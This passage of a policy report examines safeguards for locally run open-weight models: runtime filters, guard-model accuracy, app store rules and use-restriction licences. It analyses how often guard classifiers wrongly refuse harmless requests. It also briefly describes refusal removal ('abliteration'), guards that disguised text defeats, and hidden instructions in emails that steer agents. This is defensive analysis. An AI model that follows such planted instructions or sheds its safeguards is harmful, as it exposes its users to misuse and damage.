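A filter in a few popular runtimes could protect people who have never heard of a guard model. It would also cover models from every publisher, including models with weak safety training. Ollama's Mac and Windows apps download updates automatically, so a new default filter could reach people who installed the software long ago.

People seem to keep defaults. llama.cpp fetches Q4_K_M unless the user chooses something else, Ollama's library usually does the same, and SentinelLABS found that format on 48% of hosts. This is only weak evidence that people would leave a default filter on, because Q4_K_M is also a good compromise between size and quality, while a filter that keeps interrupting people gives them a reason to turn it off.

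The filter would mainly benefit users who are not trying to get round it, such as a parent who sets up a homework helper or a small business that puts a chatbot on its website. Even an imperfect filter might catch the replies that cause them trouble.

### The case against

llama.cpp and Ollama publish their source code under licences that let anyone change it. A programmer could remove a filter, rebuild the program and share the result, much as people already share models without refusals. LM Studio's desktop program is not open source, so its filter would be harder to remove, but a user could load the same GGUF file in another program. A runtime filter would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker.

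Ollama promises in its documentation that it does not see prompts when a model runs on the user's machine. A filter on the same machine could check prompts without breaking that promise or needing an internet connection. Privacy is a much stronger objection to a filter that sends prompts elsewhere for checking or reports users who break a rule.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Novelists, hospitals and malware analysts all use a runtime through the same interface, and the runtime cannot distinguish between them. When hosted safeguards blocked Hugging Face's security team during the July 2026 attack, the team could switch to a model on its own computers. A compulsory filter in the runtime might have blocked the same work again. The application builder usually knows more about the users and their needs.

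A filter also uses memory and time. A guard model the size of Granite 4.2 8B would roughly double the memory needed to run Granite, which matters on a laptop that can barely hold one model. Smaller guards need less memory, but somebody still has to maintain them and handle complaints about wrong decisions. The llama.cpp volunteers would have to do this work while they still have security flaws to fix.

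A filter makes the most sense in programs aimed at ordinary users, such as LM Studio and Ollama's desktop version, where it could be on by default and easy to turn off. It makes less sense in llama.cpp, which other developers build into products with very different users.

Runtimes could also add checks that don't require judging anyone's text. They could show the licence and parent model when the file records them, and warn users when the uploader has labelled a model "abliterated". llama.cpp could compare each download's hash with the one on the hub. Like a key for public servers, these measures would be easy to add, and hardly anyone would have a reason to remove them.

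### Would common ownership change this?

With the llama.cpp team now at Hugging Face, one company can coordinate the hub and the runtime. Hugging Face already holds the tags, licences and moderation decisions for the models on its site, and llama.cpp contacts the site whenever someone uses it to download a model from there. The company could send a warning with the file. It could also test whether the chat template in the repository reaches the running model intact, which would address part of Gerganov's complaint.

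The announced aims focus on convenience. In the statement Willison quotes, the partners plan "single-click" integration with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, and easier packaging for casual users. They mention quality control but no checks on content. Some integration is already in place, as llama.cpp now stores its downloads in the standard Hugging Face folder, where the company's other tools can use them.

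Users could easily avoid any rule that Hugging Face built into the download. llama.cpp downloads from Hugging Face by default, but users can switch it to ModelScope or another site by changing one setting. Ollama has its own library and decides what to release. Common ownership would make it easier to coordinate good defaults, but it would not give Hugging Face control over people who want something else.

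Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would bring still more of the chain under one owner, but the deal has not closed. The companies announced the $12.9 billion deal on 3 September 2026. As of 4 December, it still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected it to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until it closes, Nvidia cannot tell Hugging Face or the llama.cpp team what to build.

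After the deal, Nvidia would own the hub, have more than 500 of its own models on it, employ the llama.cpp team and make many of the chips that run the models. It also has its own guard models. No other company would be as well placed to test a safeguard from training to a user's graphics card, or to include a guard model with the runtime.

Nvidia's commercial interests may favor the opposite, since it sells more chips when more people run models themselves. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promises to keep Hugging Face open to every developer's models and to competitors' hardware. The plans for the platform mention safety once, in a list with reliability and model evaluation. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face would remain independent, so Nvidia might leave decisions about harmful models to the existing staff.

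A company that could put a filter on most local computers could also favour its own products there. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The reported questions are about competition, so regulators could approve the purchase without deciding what Nvidia should do about unsafe models.

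## What safeguards can application builders add?

An application builder usually knows who will use the program and can set limits to suit them. A child's homework helper can block sexual content, for example, while a malware analyst's notebook allows attack code.

### What only the application decides

A builder chooses who can use the application, which files and accounts the model can read, which tools it can call and which calls need a person's approval. The builder also decides what to log and whether to run a guard model. Buytaert adds rate limits, isolation and rollback, the ability to undo an action.

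An agent with read-only access to a mailbox cannot send a message, even if an email contains hidden instructions to do so. A guard that checks only the user's request would miss those instructions. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small guard model and states that instructions in documents the guard never sees are outside the model's scope.

People who have to approve every step an agent takes will probably stop reading the requests. It makes more sense for the application to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting a file that has no backup. Logs help with the mistakes that get through, because the owner can check what an agent changed overnight. But a log on one laptop cannot reveal abuse across thousands of customers, as a hosted service's logs can.

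The builder is also the first person who can test the model, template, prompt, guard and tools together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that most audits examine either the model alone or the finished application from outside, and so miss how the parts affect each other. Each party usually sees only the parts it manages, so a builder can find that a combination fails but may be unable to tell whether the publisher or the quantizer caused the failure.

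### How accurate are guard models?

Researchers usually score guards with F1, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 downloadable guards on the same tests, including an English set called Aegis-2.0. The table shows six of the guards. Its memory column gives the calculated size of the weights alone, at 4.5 bits per weight.

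| Guard | Parameters, billions | Memory, GB | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Median time per check, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 4.5 | 86 | 84 | 153 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4 | 2.3 | 86 | 83 | 97 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 85 | 82 | 37 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 0.3 | 82 | 80 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 6.8 | 71 | 63 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 | 0.6 | 73 | 61 | 21 |

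HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score on requests may be inflated, because at least 21% of those test items overlapped with its training data. The ranking of the other guards has some independent support from *Exstill* (2026), which also found Qwen3Guard 4B the strongest of the guards it compared. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 points lower in English.

Larger guard models don't always perform better. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that is 10 to 40 times smaller than competing models but scored within 1.4 points of the best one. ShieldGemma-27B, the largest model compared, did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

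A guard model can have a good F1 score and still raise many false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four guards scored between 82.8 and 84.9 overall, but one of them, WildGuard, passed only 77% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 were consistently much better at catching unsafe content than at allowing safe content.

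Guards also do worse when people disguise their requests. Oblakov and colleagues tested this in Russian. Qwen3Guard 4B missed 9% of harmful requests in plain Russian and 18% when the researchers altered the text, for example by swapping letters or typing it in the wrong keyboard layout. It missed 33% of harmful replies, though there were only about 60 and the researchers gave the guard each reply without the question. The smallest Qwen3Guard, which nearly matched the larger versions in English, missed more in all three tests.

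### Fitting a guard on a 16 GB laptop

Granite 4.2 8B takes about 4.5 GB of memory at 4.5 bits per weight, and a guard model of the same size takes another 4.5 GB. If each model needs 1 GB for its cache and other working memory, and the operating system and a browser use 5 GB, the total is 4.5 + 4.5 + 2 + 5 = 16 GB. That fills a 16 GB laptop before the user opens anything else. Without the guard, the total is 10.5 GB.

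Even at 8 bits per weight, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters takes only about 0.6 GB of memory, which most laptops that can run Granite could spare. Compression may change what a guard flags, as it can change what a model refuses, so the builder should test the compressed copy.

Safety checks also add delay. The table's figures come from the researchers' own test system and would be different on a laptop. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards of 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per check without a graphics processor. Checking a reply also means holding it back until the model has finished. Llama.cpp's developers measured 72 tokens a second for a similar model. At that speed, the user would wait about four seconds for the model to finish a 300-token answer, plus the time for the check, before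 seeing any of it.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid running a guard model alongside the main model. The researchers, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, use the guard only during training. They train a "soft prompt", a set of about 100 numerical vectors placed before each request, so that the main model imitates what it and the guard would have done together. This adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation.

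The method is promising for phones, but the main model can also learn the guard's mistakes. Alfarra and colleagues trained with Llama Guard 3 1B, one of the weaker guards in the table, and used a larger model from the same family to judge the results. A builder also has to train a soft prompt for each model, and anyone who runs the model without that prompt gets the original behaviour.

Some guards check an agent's actions instead of its conversation. *MobileGrail* (2026) ran one through llama.cpp on a test device with a phone chip. The guard examines the current screenshot and a few recent steps, so it may catch a harmful action that began with an innocent request.

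### What a small error rate means in use

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 5 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, the guard catches 4 or 5 of them (5 × 0.9) and blocks about 20 of the 995 harmless ones (995 × 0.02). Roughly four out of five blocked requests are therefore false alarms.

At that rate, someone who makes 20 requests a day would get one wrong refusal every two or three days. Qwen3Guard 4B flagged 4% of the harmless Russian requests, which would double the number of wrong refusals. But the researchers chose those requests because they resembled harmful ones, so ordinary conversation should be wrongly flagged less often.

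The builder decides what happens when a safety classifier flags a message. A homework helper can block the reply and suggest asking a parent, while a writing program might show a warning that the author can dismiss. Neumann and Singh describe a more troubling case, a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", the application adds recent messages about deadlines, and a classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis. The builder has set the system to file a formal report in such cases, which makes the classifier's mistake much more serious.

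### How often do builders add these layers?

No published count shows how many local-model applications run a guard, restrict an agent's permissions or keep useful logs. Download figures for guard models would not provide one, because researchers and hosted services download them too. The nearest evidence is the AI Forensics audit, which found that very few popular image and video Spaces moderated their output. That result is not encouraging for local applications, because the case for a filter is stronger on a Space, where visitors are anonymous, than on a private laptop.

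The evidence on how builders choose and keep models is better. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. "Vulnerable" here means that a file might run malicious code or contain a backdoor, not that the model has weak refusals. The paper found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) named in at least one GitHub project, and 5,040 projects that named at least one of them.

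A model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone runs the model. The model named most often is a Hugging Face test file that developers mostly use in automated checks. But an ordinary text classifier, flagged for a flaw that could let it run code, appeared in 449 projects and 82 Hugging Face Spaces, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models.

The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files, excluding test code. None of the patterns checked the model's origin or compared its hash. Conditions in the code were used for things like choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the disk. The researchers also looked more closely at 554 places where code loaded a flagged model, and 553 lacked protection against the flaw in question. In 261 of those, a safeguard was available but the developer had left it out or switched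 it off.

Developers may never have seen the warnings. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert ordinary software projects when a component has a known flaw, but the researchers found no mature equivalent for models. The flaws they studied mostly involve Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens a file. GGUF files don't use pickle, so many local users avoid that danger. Still, a builder who never checks where a model came from is unlikely to check whether it still refuses harmful requests after quantization.

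### What Apple and Google can demand

An app store has more leverage over builders than a publisher or runtime does, because it can refuse or remove their applications. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* hold developers responsible for everything in their apps, including other companies' components. Developers must answer the age-rating questions honestly and get consent before recording what users do. An app may not download code that changes its features after review. Apple apparently doesn't count model weights as such code, since it has approved apps that download models.

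Apple's rule 4.7 covers chatbots and other software that an app offers but does not contain when Apple reviews it. The developer must provide a way to filter objectionable material, a way to report it and an age restriction for content above the app's rating. Apple does not say whether a model downloaded later counts as such a chatbot.

Another rule requires apps to filter material that users post and to provide a way to report it. In June 2026 Apple added that developers must remove violating content and present a plan to improve, or risk removal from the store, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). These requirements fit a social network better than a private conversation on a phone.

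Google's app policy makes developers responsible for preventing chatbots and image generators from producing offensive content. Its examples include malicious code and sexual deepfakes. Users must be able to report content without leaving the app. The policy applies based on what an app does, so running the model on the phone does not by itself exempt it.

In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (August 2026), Aquino, who runs trust and safety for Google Play, advises developers to add checks on inputs and outputs and not to rely only on a model's own safeguards. He says Google tests apps repeatedly after approval and can cut off their advertising income. He also advises developers to monitor failed attempts at misuse. This is difficult for an offline app that promises to collect no data, though its users could still choose to send a report.

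Google exempts productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts. The exemption makes sense for offensive text, but it could leave harmful actions by agents uncovered. A mail assistant with permission to send and delete email can do damage without writing anything offensive.

### What the stores have enforced

In 2023, Apple refused an update that added ChatGPT features to the email app BlueMail, as MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older App Store Rating* (2023) reported. Apple required the developer to raise the age rating from 4 to 17 or add a content filter.

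The stores have done less well with "nudify" apps, which Apple and Google both ban. In January 2026, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) identified 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Apple said it had removed 24, and Google suspended several, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. In April, Campaign for Accountability found that the stores were still approving some of these apps and leading people to them through search suggestions and advertisements. Apple then removed 15 more of the flagged apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

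Apple has also removed Anything, an app for building other apps with AI, under its rule against downloaded code. Gadget Hacks reports that Apple accepts apps made with AI but objects to apps that create and run other apps on the device. Apple could raise the same objection to a local iPhone agent that writes and runs its own tools.

None of these cases appears to have been about the output of a downloaded language model. Apple's store also carries apps advertised as not refusing requests. Private LLM's release notes, in the listing *Discover the Ultimate Privacy-Focused AI Assistant on iOS*, list an "abliterated" Qwen3 4B made with Heretic, for devices with at least 6 GB of memory. The page for *Layla*, which runs language and image models on the phone, advertises "no censorship". Either app might have a filter that its listing doesn't mention, but Apple's review clearly doesn't exclude all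 unrestricted variants.

Google says that people who already have an app can keep using it after it is removed from its app store, but they can no longer update it. A developer who fixed a safety problem after the removal could not deliver the fix to them through the store.

Builders can also avoid the stores. Ollama and LM Studio offer their desktop programs on their own websites. In the European Union and Japan, Apple allows other iPhone app marketplaces and applies a shorter list of rules to the apps they carry. That list includes the ban on downloaded code and the age restriction for chatbots, but omits the requirement to filter and report objectionable material.

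### When the user is also the builder

Someone who follows the commands on bartowski's page and connects Granite to OpenClaw has built an application for one person. Nobody else chose its permissions, and no app store reviewed it. Even iPhone owners can install apps they made themselves, free of charge, using Apple's developer software. This builder has no customers, unlike a company that sells a similar assistant, which might face product liability.

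Buytaert's scheme would give this one person both the builder's and the user's duties. That is reasonable for misuse but less so for accidents, because the person may have accepted OpenClaw's default settings without realising that doing so was a design decision. The developers of agent software therefore have a great deal of influence over people who build for themselves. An agent that starts with access to one empty folder, and asks before accessing anything else, protects someone who never opens the settings.

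A guard model is less useful when people run an agent on their own computers. Anyone who wants harmful text can turn the guard off, and other users will mostly notice its false alarms. Limiting the agent's permissions is more useful because it also protects the owner from the agent's mistakes and from instructions hidden by other people. Running the agent under a separate account, with no saved passwords and only copies of important files, uses almost no memory and doesn't depend on a classifier.

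A parent who set up an assistant for their own work may let a child use it for homework, with the same model and the same access to the family's email. The parent is then a builder responsible for another user, but nothing in the software indicates that their role has changed.

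## What do licences that restrict use achieve?

A use-restriction licence lets people copy and modify a model but forbids listed uses. It can set rules for people whom filters and app store reviews don't reach, such as a parent who lets a child use a home-made assistant. Its effect depends on whether the terms legally bind the person running the model and whether anyone enforces them.

### What the terms forbid and require

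Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come from ordinary software and do not forbid any particular use. OpenRAIL licences, named after "open and responsible AI", let people share and change a model but attach a list of banned uses. Meta and Google have written their own licences, which combine banned uses with commercial terms.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | What later users must receive | What ends the permission |
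|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | The copyright notice and licence text | Nothing stated |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence text, existing notices and a note of any changed files | Suing over patents in the work ends the patent permission |
| OpenRAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion | Listed harms, such as harassment and giving medical advice | The list of banned uses, as binding terms | The publisher may restrict use that breaks the terms |
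| Llama 3.1 | Everything in Meta's acceptable use policy, including military use | The agreement, a notice and, for derivatives, a name that starts with "Llama" | Any breach lets Meta end it, and the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma 2 | Everything in Google's prohibited use policy, including making pornography | The agreement and its use restrictions | Any breach lets Google end it, and the user must then delete the model |

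Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compared the policies of major AI companies and found that they commonly ban illegal activity, impersonation, sexual material and unsupervised professional advice. For some of these uses the licence is the only safeguard, because the models readily comply with requests for them. Henderson and Lemley report that models gave medical, financial and legal advice on request, although their publishers' terms prohibited it.

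Few licence clauses deal directly with unrestricted variants, but Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing the model's safety measures. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have no such rule, so abliterating a model released under them is not a breach.

Other clauses protect the publisher's business. Llama 2's licence barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 and required derivative models to carry the Llama name instead.

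Ending the permission changes little in practice for a copy on a private computer, since the publisher still cannot recall the file.

### Which licences current models carry

Many leading open-weight models now have licences that don't restrict use. The developer blog tianpan.co (2026) lists recent Qwen text models, Mistral Small, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 as being under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, and GLM-5.3's terms are close to MIT. The choice of licence can also affect a publisher's duties under the EU's AI Act, which treats some openly licensed models more leniently.

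Permissive terms are also the most common on Hugging Face as a whole. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted about 605,000 licence entries for models in April 2025 and found that 62.8% were permissive and 19.0% were AI-specific, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from licences that allow any use. Its data end in August 2025, so they largely predate the models on tianpan.co's list.

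Licences can differ between models in the same family, and between a model's code and its weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), an interpretability study, lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but a research licence that forbids commercial use for the 3 billion version. A small business that chose the 3 billion version to fit its laptops could not use it commercially. Google applied Apache 2.0 to Gemma 2's code but not to its weights.

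Some customers want a model because its publisher has no say in how they use it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified systems with no connection to OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate".

### The copyright route

Copyright would be the strongest basis for a restriction, because it applies even to people who have never dealt with the publisher. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, and a licence lets others copy it on certain conditions. Someone who breaks a condition no longer has permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court enforced the terms of an open-source software licence in this way.

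A licence can restrict use through copyright only if the publisher owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think publishers probably don't, at least in the United States. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have "creative control" over a work. People choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in its weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. That case concerned a picture made by a machine, not model weights, so it supports Henderson and Lemley's argument but doesn't settle it.

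Their second reason is that copyright does not protect a method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning input into output. A publisher could reply that compiled software is also an unreadable string of numbers, yet copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights.

Publishers have other arguments, but they look weaker. One is that the weights are a protected compilation of the training data. American law protects a compilation only if its selection or arrangement is creative, and collecting whatever is available on the internet is hardly creative. Another is that the software released with a model is clearly copyrighted, so anyone who runs that software must accept the terms. Local users can instead run the model with llama.cpp, which the publishers didn't write.

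Even if the weights are validly copyrighted, the owner might not be able to enforce every ban in the licence through copyright law. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are the other promises in a licence. Breaking a covenant is a breach of contract but not copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court required a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights for there to be infringement. A ban on giving medical advice concerns what somebody does with a copy, so a court might treat it as a covenant even if the licence calls it a condition.

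Henderson and Lemley also consider the American law against breaking digital locks. A publisher might argue that a model's refusals are a lock and that abliteration breaks it. Henderson and Lemley doubt this argument would succeed, because refusals fail easily in normal use and mostly limit what a model will write rather than access to a copyrighted work.

### The contract route

A contract does not depend on copyright, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository must first accept the terms, which probably creates a contract. But if that person makes a 4-bit copy and uploads it without requiring others to accept the terms, someone else can download the copy with a single Ollama command and never see Meta's agreement.

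Meta may have a claim against the quantizer for failing to pass on the terms. Its position against the second person depends on whether copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful. If it does, that person needs permission to copy them, and Meta grants it only on its conditions. If it doesn't, Meta has little to rely on because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, contracts don't bind the whole world as IP rights do.

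Someone who downloads a quantized copy of a Meta model might be bound by Meta's licence if the quantizer's page displayed the terms clearly. Most US courts enforce a website's terms when visitors had reasonable notice of them. Notice is harder to argue when the person typed a command copied from a forum. Meta would also gain little from winning a case against the quantizer, because the harm is hard to put a price on and the defendant may be a pseudonymous hobbyist.

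American publishers face a further obstacle called pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract claims rest on state law. Courts disagree about which contract claims are overridden. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a contract that banned commercial use of an uncopyrighted database. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius tried to use its terms of service to stop Google copying lyrics it did not own. In 2024 a California judge went further and held that the social network X could not use its terms to control the copying of its users' public posts.

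Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to withstand this objection better than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating people protects privacy, and a rule against writing malware protects public safety, so neither merely recreates a right to control copying. But Henderson and Lemley warn that even these terms would be at risk if other courts followed the California judge.

Safety terms are therefore most likely to be enforceable under contract law, which binds the fewest local users. This analysis comes from two American scholars, who say the law needs a test case. Others have raised similar doubts about whether copyright protects weights under Canadian and EU law.

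### How often the terms disappear

People can comply only with licence terms they know about. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licences of parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement, but Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT.

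The 15% rate of change may look modest partly because it includes the many models that had permissive licences to begin with. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed only models whose licences restricted harmful uses. They collected records for 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,916 restricted models at the head of a family, with 133,812 descendants within ten steps. Each step is one modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantizing, so a model that is abliterated and then quantized is two steps from the original.

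The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, roughly a third would still show one after two steps and an eighth after four. Xu and colleagues counted a restriction as present if the licence text contained one or if the repository named a standard licence that contains one. Their classifier agreed with human-checked labels 95% of the time, so errors in reading licences are unlikely to explain the decline.

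Xu and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which a model passed only if an outsider could work out from public records what terms applied to it. A model failed if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing, or if it merged parents with conflicting terms that nobody had reconciled. Only 38% of descendants passed after one step. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call this limit of seven steps the "governance horizon".

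For people who run models at home, the loss at the first step matters more than the limit at the seventh. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. bartowski's copy of Granite is one step from IBM's original, and most popular quantized files are similarly close to their source.

Licence restrictions carry over better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues followed strict open-source licences through PyPI, the main library of Python packages, and scored the licences of dependent packages from 1 (most restrictive) to 0. The average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Python packages list the other packages they need in a form that software can read, whereas a modified model contains its parent's weights but works without any record of where they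 came from.

These figures describe only what people can find out about their legal obligations. Xu and colleagues stress that an obligation still applies even if somebody left a field blank.

### From the hub to the application

Licence terms disappear even more often when developers build a model into an application. In a 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of GitHub projects with those of the Hugging Face models their code loaded. They judged that the licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and projects. In most of these conflicts, the model had AI-specific terms and the project had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific terms led to a project that kept such terms.

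The audit also shows that the rate of conflicts depends on how the licences are interpreted. Conflicts appeared in 3.2% of the same links when they were checked against a compatibility table used by an EU licensing tool, and in 1.1% when they were checked against a table from an earlier academic study. Those tables were designed for ordinary software and do not cover bans on particular uses. Jewitt and colleagues read AI licences as requiring an application to include the model's terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence.

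That reading is reasonable when a developer ships the weights with the program, but it seems too strict when the program only downloads them from the publisher's page. The MIT label on such a project covers the developer's code, and a user who fetches Llama from Meta's gated repository still has to accept Meta's terms. Users are more likely to miss the terms when the program fetches an ungated copy. The audit's 35.5% therefore probably overstates the share of users who never see the terms, though nobody has measured by how much.

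Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, extended the work to 232,270 chains that each run from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every licence was known, AI-specific terms were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 dropped its AI-specific label. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, but the result is close enough to the earlier one to suggest that such terms rarely carry over to applications.

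Defiance is probably not the main cause of these licence conflicts. In the 2025 audit, developers could have resolved 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence for their own project. In the later study, developers kept copyleft licences, which require anyone who shares a modified version to keep it open, in 39.0% of the steps from model to application. Copyleft also imposes duties, but developers have known it for decades and have tools that flag it. They have no comparable tool for detecting that a model's licence bans surveillance.

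### What publishers have enforced

Meta made the best-known attempt to enforce a model's terms in March 2023, after its first LLaMA model leaked. It sent takedown notices to sites such as GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that protects a host from liability if it removes infringing files when the copyright owner complains. An uploader can object, and the host may then restore the file unless the owner sues. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. No court had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

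Those notices concerned unauthorised copying. By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no publisher that had sued over a forbidden use. They regard sexual images of real people as a perfect test case, because almost all licences for open image models prohibit them and many people plainly make them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, not the models' publishers, sued the owners of websites that produced such images, relying on California's law against unfair business practices.

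Henderson and Lemley suspect that publishers are reluctant to sue over their licence terms because they don't want to set a precedent. Many trained their models on material collected from websites whose terms forbade it. A publisher that sued over its own terms could weaken them if it lost, and a win could give those websites a stronger case against it. Cost does not explain the reluctance, since some of these publishers are among the richest companies in the world.

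Providers of hosted models can enforce their terms without going to court, by closing accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

The most serious reported breach involved the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the case as evidence that the terms of open-weight models are often hard to enforce.

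The breach of Meta's ban on military use of Llama is strong evidence that such bans are hard to enforce, but weaker evidence about harm. The work was reported in a research paper and used a model that was already old, so it is unclear whether the resulting tool was ever useful to anyone. But the ban was one of Meta's most explicit, and when the company learned of the breach it could do little except object. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The ban therefore reflected Meta's choice of customers as well as a judgement about safety.

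A publisher that wanted to sue would first have to prove that the offending model was derived from its own. Comparing the two models' weights can help, but the test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) produces "a similarity score, not a legal determination". Similarity alone does not show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that tracking a licence requires knowing which model descends from the other, which methods that compare two models' outputs cannot show.

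### The case for restricting use anyway

A licence can influence people who would never end up in court. Hospitals and banks usually have lawyers who read the terms before anyone installs a model, and who would not approve a banned use just because the publisher probably wouldn't sue. tianpan.co advises companies to keep a list of every model they use and its licence, and to review it regularly. Organisations with this kind of legal review are the most likely to respect a restriction, but they are also the least likely to run a harassment campaign.

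Licences also give a hub grounds for removing models. Hugging Face relied on one when it removed the models that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. That case also shows the risk, because the licence banned political speech that many people would want to protect. A hub that writes its own rules, as Civitai did for models of real people, does not need to establish which licence applies. Licences matter most when the publisher has forbidden a use that the hub's rules don't cover.

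A third argument is that the terms tell people what the publisher considers unacceptable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues for combining the model card with an acceptable use policy and a licence that gives the policy legal form. It also accepts that these documents need technical safeguards, enforcement and suitable laws behind them. For someone at home, the terms could prevent an honest mistake, such as using a general model to interpret a scan, but only if the person reads them. The evidence on lost licences suggests that many people never see them.

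Henderson and Lemley worry that broad licence restrictions discourage honest safety research, since testing a model for dangerous behaviour can look like a breach. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban. A law binds everyone, including someone who downloaded a copy without the licence attached, and a public authority can enforce it without owning any rights in the model. California has taken a middle course by making some AI developers require a safeguard in their licences and revoke the licence of anyone who removes it.

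The evidence favours Henderson and Lemley on deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to make malware can choose a capable model under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, or ignore the terms of any other model. No publisher is known to have penalised anyone for doing so. For careful companies and honest users, the main problem is that the terms get lost as models are passed on, which is easier to fix than deliberate misuse.

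Hubs could fix part of the problem. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which Hugging Face would fill in a missing licence from the parent model. The seven-step limit did not change when the hub applied this rule to fewer than half of the models with missing terms, partly because many model families have no usable licence to inherit. Requiring a declared licence for every model worked better. When the hub applied that rule to three-quarters of them, the limit rose to about 20 steps on average, though results varied widely. But the simulation treated models with no known terms as restricted, which would impose bans that their makers may never have wanted.

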